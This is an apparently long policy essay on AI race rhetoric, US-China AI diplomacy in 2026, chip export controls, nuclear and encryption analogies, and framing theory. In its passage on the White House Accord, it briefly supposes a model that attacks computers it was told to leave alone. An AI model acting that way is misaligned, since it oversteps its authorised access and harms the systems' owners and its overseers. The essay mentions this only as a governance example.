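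Estimates of the gap also vary with the speaker's purpose. The Commission used "neck and neck" in 2024 as a reason to hurry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. These statements can all be true, since they concern different technologies at different times. But if being level and being well ahead are both reasons to speed up, it is hard to say what evidence would be a reason to slow down.

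The Manhattan Project is a warning that a race can begin with a mistake about the rival and continue after people discover the mistake, because by then the project has its own staff, budget and purpose. American and British scientists began it largely because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany gave up any serious attempt to build one in 1942. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to beat, he left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

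### Brakes and hotlines in 2026

Safety rules and diplomacy each had a mixed year in 2026, though both should have had a bad one if the race rhetoric had the effects its critics fear.

In early June, the administration issued the weakened testing order and, days later, a national security memorandum on AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead sees the two directives as a more cautious, "custodial" approach than the administration's earlier policy of giving companies a free hand. Both readings make sense if AI is seen as something like a weapon, because an army wants to use its weapons quickly and keep a close watch on who else has them.

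In June the government did effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting them under export controls. It worked with the company to improve security before allowing them back, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Holding up two of the country's most capable models shows that the administration cared about more than speed. But export controls keep a technology from foreigners and do not in themselves make it safer. Officials later discussed a review framework with the main developers but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology.

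By late September the president was again refusing to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, the day after his government announced an agreement with China on AI risks, he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

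The Accord has four layers. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the arrangement as voluntary.

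None of this obliges a company to stop. A developer could follow all four layers, learn that its new model attacks computers it was told to leave alone, and still release it once a board committee was satisfied. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little harsh, because outside evaluators add to a company's own tests, and their findings may embarrass a firm into acting. The vice president openly praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

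On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and "ensure that America continues to lead the World". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge; the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "The risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government.

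The Force's remit is broader than Clayton's remark suggests. It is to examine how companies report breaches and hacks and, unlike the generals of the Manhattan Project, to consult consumers and religious organisations. In November the Justice Department added its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) gives the task force's purpose as protecting American AI from manipulation by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, a policy that treats AI as a valuable asset to guard. No one has announced that either body has authority to make a developer slow down.

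The agreement with China came out of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments promised regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but China's State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue". The difference seems to have done no harm, perhaps because both sides understood "SI" to mean ordinary AI.

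To prepare for the next meeting on 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China should have "no illusions about the differences" between them, and that they would compete while trying to prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's use of advanced American chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent remotely in data centres abroad.

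Xi and Trump met anyway, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and were conspicuously friendly. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a hug at the airport and a Chinese statement promising more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also in The Straits Times, reports that the disputes over chips remained unresolved. A fourth meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

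Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that talk of a race would make cooperation harder, and it may have, but two governments that openly described themselves as competitors for supremacy still set up a warning channel within a few months. Washington and Moscow had similarly agreed on their Cold War hotline in 1963, during an arms race that continued for decades, because neither wanted a war to begin by accident.

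According to Bessent, the Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding that AI should never launch a major military action without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so this would extend the same principle to conventional war. Only the American account gives any detail. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, a statement that could apply to almost any use of AI.

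Such a promise is valuable if it stops a machine from starting a war. It is also easy to make, because generals in both countries want to keep that decision for themselves, and Bessent did not explain how either side would check that the other was keeping it. He told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which seems right. In the terms of the game, the two governments have so far agreed on things that set neither of them back in the race. Neither has offered to hold back, so they have not tried to raise the probability that both will.

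## Nonproliferation: chips, model weights and an international agency

The United States and China have not agreed to hold back from building advanced AI, but since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to build it. Officials' views of AI affect how they describe chip sales. If a Malaysian firm fills a data centre with American chips, officials who see AI as an economic asset will call it adoption, which the White House's AI Action Plan encourages, while those who see AI as a weapon will call it proliferation and ask who else will use the chips.

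Nonproliferation also offers a ready-made set of policies. Governments restrict the materials for a nuclear bomb, refuse to hand over finished bombs, and let IAEA inspectors check for cheating. People who want the same for AI usually compare chips to uranium, a trained model's weights to a finished bomb, and a new agency to the IAEA. The comparison works fairly well for chips and badly for weights. How well it works for an agency depends on what the inspectors would have to find out.

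### Chips as uranium, weights as the bomb

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares training an AI model with enriching uranium. Miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and a plant enriches it to a low level for reactors or a high level for bombs. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, so outsiders have a chance to monitor them.

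In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues correct the usual comparison of chips to uranium. A chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. A country can therefore use the same chips to train one model after another until the chips wear out, whereas it has to replace uranium that it has used up.

| Nuclear technology | AI | Where the match holds | Where it fails |
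|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Advanced chip | Hard to make; few suppliers | Gives off no radiation; foreigners can rent it remotely |
| Enrichment plant | Large data centre | Big, expensive and hungry for power | Its purpose is invisible from outside |
| Enriched uranium or a bomb | Model weights | Rivals and thieves want them | Copies cost almost nothing |
| IAEA | A new agency | Inspectors could count hardware | They would also need to know what it computes |

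Chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology, because some steps in making advanced chips have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Finding the chips afterwards is harder. Many nuclear inspections depend on radioactivity, which chips don't have, so Sastry and colleagues think customs officers will have more trouble spotting chips at a border than nuclear material. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, disagreed. Alper (2025), in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, quotes him as saying that the chips come in server racks that "are eight feet tall and weigh two tons", so it is easy to verify where they are. He is right that racks are easy to count once an inspector is allowed into the building. But chips, unlike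 enriched uranium, can be used remotely, so a Chinese company can use a rack in Malaysia without moving it. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

Nuclear inspectors pay close attention to "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. A rough equivalent for AI is easy to calculate. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train, and that an Nvidia H200 chip performs 10^15 operations a second at best and 40% of that in practice. The time needed with *n* chips is then:

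10^26 ÷ (*n* × 4 × 10^14) seconds

Training would take about ten and a half years with 750 chips, nine and a half months with 10,000, and a month with 100,000. A limit on chips can therefore significantly affect how soon a country gets a model. But training methods improve much faster than bomb designs. If better methods halved the number of operations needed each year, training on 10,000 chips would take only ten weeks after two years. This is why Sastry and colleagues say that controlling computing power may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it.

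They find no nuclear parallel for the release of a model's weights. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because the materials are hard to get. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip training, which takes far more computing power than running the model.

### Nuclear weapons for North Korea

Amodei said in Davos that selling H200 chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and bragging that Boeing made the casings. He was claiming that the buyer is dangerous, that the product could be decisive, and that the seller gets nothing worth having in return. The third claim comes from the part about Boeing. His opponents dispute it most, because they think the United States gains a lot when other countries build AI on American chips.

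In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel put the nuclear comparison to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who called it "lunacy". Patel tried enriched uranium instead, which also has good and bad uses. Huang called that "a lousy analogy", arguing that a chip is something the Chinese "can make themselves". Patel eventually settled for saying that a chip is not a nuclear weapon but "enables a weapon of a kind", since a model trained on it might find unknown flaws in American software. Huang answered that the same logic would apply to memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States restricts exports of equipment for making advanced memory chips.

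Huang's own argument was about markets. He said that half the world's AI developers are in China, and that if Chinese companies design their open models to run best on Huawei's chips, those chips will spread around the world with the models. Patel thought Huang contradicted himself by claiming both that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. This explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but it also implies that Nvidia's chips would help them.

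How much H200s would help China is a factual question, and estimates vary. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that the H200 is six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make one as good for two years. Patel's figures put Huawei's chip at between a third and a half of the H200's performance. Huang said Chinese companies could make up the difference by using more chips, since they have plenty of electricity. If he is right, selling them H200s would mainly save them money and power. But Patel is concerned about the next few years, and Chinese founders say they are short of computing power.

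In May, Huang called the comparison with atomic bombs "stupid". According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his children, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. This answers anyone who thinks every chip is a weapon, but not those who want to limit large shipments of the best ones. Granite kitchen worktops contain uranium, and that is no reason to lift controls on large shipments of uranium.

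Sacks also defended chip sales as a way to compete with Huawei. In July 2025 the government let Nvidia resume selling China a weaker chip, the H20. Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that he expected the sales to blunt Huawei's efforts to win a bigger share of the world market. Two days after Amodei's remark, Sacks warned that America could "lose the AI race" through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He may not have had Amodei in mind, though Amodei's comparison with North Korean nuclear weapons was a very pessimistic view of chip exports.

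Ben Thompson accepts Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons for the sake of argument, but concludes in Stratechery that it makes Amodei's policy of cutting China off from advanced chips more dangerous. The world depends for those chips on TSMC, a company in Taiwan, which China claims. As long as Chinese companies need TSMC's chips, China has a strong reason to leave the island alone. Cutting them off gives China less to lose by destroying TSMC. If AI is also as powerful as nuclear weapons, Thompson thinks the best move for a China that can't have it is to make sure nobody else can either.

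Thompson is probably right that the export rules give China more reason to attack Taiwan, but how much more is doubtful. An attack could mean war with the United States, and China would also lose the many ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan, which the rules don't cover. His remedy of selling China chips to keep it dependent works only if China is willing to depend on them. He admits that selling them would probably also let America's adversaries get autonomous weapons sooner.

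### From a rule on weights to a rule on rentals

The Biden administration came closest to a full nonproliferation policy. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it announced an "AI diffusion" rule that required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the rule exempted certain allies and small orders, such as those from universities. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided".

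The rule also placed the first export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private. Anyone could still publish weights, and the control did not apply to a private model less powerful than the best published one. Regulators had evidently accepted that they could not recall a model that was already on the internet.

The control never had any effect because in May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The government still used export controls against particular models, including two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

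Meanwhile, the United States eased chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, which Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes as roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best. In January the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of the seller's shipments to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

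China was reluctant to buy the H200 chips. Within a week of Trump's announcement, Sacks said the Chinese had seen through the American strategy and were "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China approved its first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. James reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

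Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below the usual price.

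This record is a problem for both sides of the argument. Beijing limited imports of the H200, so it doesn't seem to regard the chip as comparable to a nuclear weapon. But Sacks had hoped that American competition would weaken Huawei, and the import limits prevented that. Beijing seems to have treated chips as a strategic asset and worried most about depending on a foreign supplier.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department turned to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, after a scandal drew attention to the problem. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

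The November rule leaves the older controls in place. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a Chinese-owned company anywhere. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries. It also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which comes to about 15,800 units. The limit is about 750 H200s, the same figure as in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

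In effect, the Commerce Department has chosen its own "significant quantity" of computing power. By the breakout calculation, it is strict, since 750 chips would need a decade to train a model at the old threshold, but they could run many copies of an existing model. The rule also tries to separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones by exempting systems that recommend products to shoppers and videos to social media users.

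Another provision resembles the IAEA's continuing checks on nuclear material. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies. Data centres must know who owns their customers, and exporters must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Congress is considering bills that would go further, including one to track chips after export.

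### The case against the nonproliferation model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that this approach is based on a mistake. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel". A cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think chips do not. Smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China despite tight controls, Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware.

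Horowitz and Kahn also argue that how much AI helps a country is a matter of degree. Even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so it makes sense to fight hard over whether a state has one. A country with last year's AI model is only somewhat worse off than a country with this year's. They accept that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the concept "ambiguous and unproven".

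They do not deny that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they argue that having more people with physics doctorates would also help, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. They overlook that a doctorate takes years and a university can notice a student who behaves strangely, whereas a model can help thousands of strangers on the day of its release.

Defenders of input controls can accept much of this. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and Sastry and colleagues say nearly the same. They differ mainly over whether this delay justifies the drawbacks of the controls. The delay may be very valuable if a government uses an extra year to repair the software in hospitals and power stations, but Horowitz and Kahn have the stronger argument if it uses the year to sell more chips elsewhere.

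The nuclear nonproliferation regime has not stopped every country from getting the bomb either. According to an article in Asterisk, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the early 1960s, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, with many others to follow. Four of the eight, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built one, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them. This restraint was partly due to American promises to defend allies, but controls also slowed countries down and gave them time to change their minds. A country would find it harder to give up AI because it has so many civilian uses.

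Horowitz and Kahn's strongest argument may be that if open-weight models are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and controlling a few leading companies will achieve little. The argument depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. The UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months that December. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models, many of them open, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. All these estimates predate the strongest models of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

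A lag of three to eight months would mean that even perfect security at the leading companies would keep a given level of ability from the public for less than a year. By contrast, most countries still lack nuclear weapons after eight decades. But the lag estimates rely on general benchmarks, and an open model could match a closed one on exam questions while remaining much worse at carrying out a long cyberattack. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, which they could stop doing.

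Chip controls might lengthen the lag. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. So far the claim rests on DePue's own research, which he described in a post on X. If he is right, the controls have failed badly, but some of the best open models also depend on American hardware, and a government able to enforce the controls could slow their development.

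### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international agency with broader powers than the IAEA has. It would be able to inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict their deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide. According to AI Frontiers, he did so when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer.

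The IAEA began work in 1957. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check those declarations. They weigh and sample material, review camera footage, check that seals are intact and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as an amount that might be enough for a bomb. It cannot stop anyone from building one, but it can report a violation to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

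The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept these inspections, though they volunteer some of their civilian sites. An AI agency with the same rules could not require inspections in the United States or China, the two countries that lead the field, so it would be nearly useless against the dangers that worry OpenAI. An agency that could inspect both OpenAI and DeepSeek would be closer to the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

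Inspectors would also have a harder job. They could start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a number, then visit data centres to check that the chips are there and that nobody has tampered with them. Sastry and colleagues discuss such measures and warn that even a visit to count chips might expose other secrets. Counting chips would show only that a country has the means to train a dangerous model. To learn whether it is training one, inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing, and the researchers judge that such monitoring is probably too intrusive for rival states to accept with current methods. Counting chips also wouldn't show whether somebody had copied the finished weights.

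Researchers may be able to solve part of this, for instance by designing hardware that proves a few facts about a computation without revealing the rest. Sastry and colleagues suggest small trials first, like the one in 1988 when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries were still aiming thousands of warheads at each other at the time, so deep distrust need not prevent a trial.

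Countries without advanced AI would want something in return for accepting limits. The nuclear treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. Hatz describes a similar proposal by O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict non-members' access to chips. Critics warn that such a club could divide the world into countries that have advanced AI and countries that may only use it. The nuclear regime has long faced a similar complaint, but it would be stronger for AI, because a country can do without nuclear power more easily than without a technology used throughout its economy.

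Horowitz and Kahn prefer organisations that set standards for things everyone uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, to the IAEA. Such standards suit most uses of AI, including those that ordinary people are likely to encounter, but they would do less to restrain a developer that wants to ignore them. A country can refuse to let an unsafe airline land, whereas a model can run on a server abroad without ever entering that country.

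### When encryption was a munition

The United States has tried to control software as a weapon before. Until 1996 it listed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as a munition alongside tanks and missiles. This made sense when armies and spies were the main users, but by the early 1990s banks and software companies needed encryption too.

The controls did not stop the software from spreading. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, which was soon circulating abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules covered software on a disk but not a printed book, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

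Companies that obeyed the rules had to sell foreigners a weaker product. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States but only 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, using idle time on other people's computers.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is a form of speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government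 relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. *Bernstein v. United States* ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the First Amendment question.

The courts therefore put pressure on the government but did not end the controls by themselves. American companies were also complaining about lost sales, and most members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to loosen the rules. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so controls that applied only to American products were mostly helping foreign competitors.

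This history is a bad sign for controls on published weights, which are as easy to copy as encryption software and which Chinese companies already give away. Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, but a US ban would not stop people abroad from using them. The precedent applies less well to chips. One person could write good encryption software on a home computer, while training a frontier model takes a data centre full of hardware that few companies can make. Encryption also mostly protects people, so its spread posed less risk.

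Bernstein's argument would also be harder for an AI developer to make. The Ninth Circuit panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. A court might well decide that publishing them is more like handing over a machine than speaking.

The weak encryption outlasted the export rules that had required it because programmers had built it into widely used software and never removed it. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could force many browsers and websites to use it, including some US government sites.

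## Whether the choice of words changes policy

When the United States listed encryption as a munition, exporting it required an arms licence. Words in laws and regulations have such consequences because officials and judges must apply them. Two courts reached different results on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic partly because one statute refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person". It is much less clear that a word in a speech or an essay, such as "superweapon", affects what governments do. Politicians who already want to race may choose words that make racing sound necessary.

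### From a label to a remedy

Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, gave the standard account of framing in a 1993 article. On his definition, people frame an issue when they select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote:

1. a definition of the problem
2. an explanation of its causes
3. a moral judgement
4. a remedy

Someone who calls AI a superweapon will probably define the problem as a rival getting it first, blame poor security at home and the rival's ambition, condemn delay as irresponsible, and recommend secrecy and speed. Someone who calls it a strategic asset is more likely to worry about slow adoption and foreign suppliers, blame firms for investing too little, and recommend subsidies. If Entman's account applies here, two groups given the same facts, each under a different label, should favour different policies.

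One of Entman's examples comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. The facts were identical, so the wording must have caused the difference.

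"Superweapon" is a less clear case because calling AI a superweapon is also a claim about what it can do. A senator who hears the word and then votes for export controls may have responded to its associations or believed the claim. In the second case, the senator has learned something useful if the claim is true.

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas says he thinks metaphors for a technology can have an effect when engineers develop it, when academics study it, when governments decide what needs attention, when they work out a policy, and when legislators and judges respond. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) explains that he sorts 55 analogies for AI into five categories by the aspect they emphasise. These are roughly what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has.

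According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas contrasts "critical strategic asset" with "generally enabling technology". He considers neither term strictly right or wrong, but thinks such choices could determine the shape of AI policy. His review is useful for identifying where wording might affect policy, but it cannot show how often this happens, because that would require also counting the metaphors that everyone ignored.

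### How leaders use past cases

Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist, studied how the American government chose to fight in Vietnam in 1965. In *Analogies at War* (1992), he argues that leaders use past cases to work through six tasks:

1. defining the new situation
2. judging what is at stake
3. suggesting what to do
4. estimating whether each option would succeed
5. judging whether each option is morally right
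6. warning of each option's dangers

Lyndon Johnson's advisers often compared Vietnam to the Korean War. The comparison led them to think that North Vietnam was committing aggression, that the stakes were high, and that American troops could succeed. They also remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border. Khong thinks the comparison explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops over a much heavier air campaign. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he did not persuade the others. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation applies the same idea to AI, arguing that people facing something unfamiliar use metaphors to "tame" it.

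Khong knew that leaders might cite history only to justify a decision they had already made. He therefore looked at what they said in private before they decided, and asked whether the analogy explained both why they acted and which option they chose.

If Khong's account applies to AI, an official who reasons from the Manhattan Project should expect a crash programme to succeed, while one who reasons from the failed Baruch Plan should expect rivals to reject an American offer. Private records could count against applying the account to AI if they showed that officials chose a policy first and found the analogy later, or that officials with quite different analogies recommended the same thing for the same reasons. Most of these records will stay secret for decades, so for now the public evidence is weaker than what Khong had on Vietnam.

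### Who has to be convinced

A third theory, securitization, comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who studied how issues become matters of security. In their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the process works like this:

1. Somebody with enough authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as the nation.
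2. The speaker says that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it.
3. An audience accepts the claim.
4. The speaker can then break rules that would normally apply.

In securitization theory, anyone can make a "securitizing move" by calling something a threat, but the move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. Calling AI a superweapon should therefore lead to exceptional measures where that audience believes it and achieve little elsewhere. It would count against the theory if governments regularly took exceptional measures on AI without persuading anyone of a threat, or if everyone accepted the threat and politics went on as usual.

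Scholars reason in a circle if they infer from an emergency measure that an audience must have accepted it. Nothing could then refute the theory, so they need separate evidence of acceptance, and polls provide some. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that Americans are three times as likely to say that China is ahead in developing AI as to say that the United States is, though many are unsure. Only 43% call American leadership extremely or very important, a rather lukewarm response after years of speeches about a race that America must win.

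The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is the closest thing so far to an exceptional measure, and the public did not demand it. Polling suggested that more Americans sided with companies that restrict military use. Defenders of the theory can answer that the audience that mattered was a few judges, and the D.C. Circuit did defer to the Pentagon during a war. That answer is reasonable, but the theory is hard to test if its defenders can choose the audience afterwards.

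### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments can isolate the effect of a word, though usually on people who have no power over policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime statistics in both versions. Mainly policing or punishment was proposed by 74% of students who read about a beast and 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

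Further experiments in the paper suggest when a metaphor works. A single word in the opening sentence produced a similar gap, 71% to 54%, among 253 adults online. But there was no gap when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In two other experiments, people chose which issue to investigate further. "Beast" made them more likely to look into police and prisons when it came in the first sentence, but had no effect when it came in the last. The researchers think an early metaphor gives readers a structure for the facts that follow. If so, "superweapon" should most affect people who hear it before they know much about AI, and have little effect on an official who has followed the subject for years.

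Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then failed to find the effect in four experiments, one with 253 Dutch readers and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. They were following up *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), in which readers chose from a list of policies instead of suggesting their own. Steen and colleagues added a neutral version that called crime just a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked readers for their preferences before showing them any text.

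People moved towards enforcement after reading a report on rising crime, whichever word it used for crime. In the largest experiment, Steen and colleagues scored preferences from 0, for choosing two reform policies, to 2, for choosing two enforcement policies. The average was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". Reading about rising crime seems to have changed people's minds, and the metaphor seems to have added nothing. Similarly, any long article about the dangers of AI could make readers want more control, whatever the writer calls AI.

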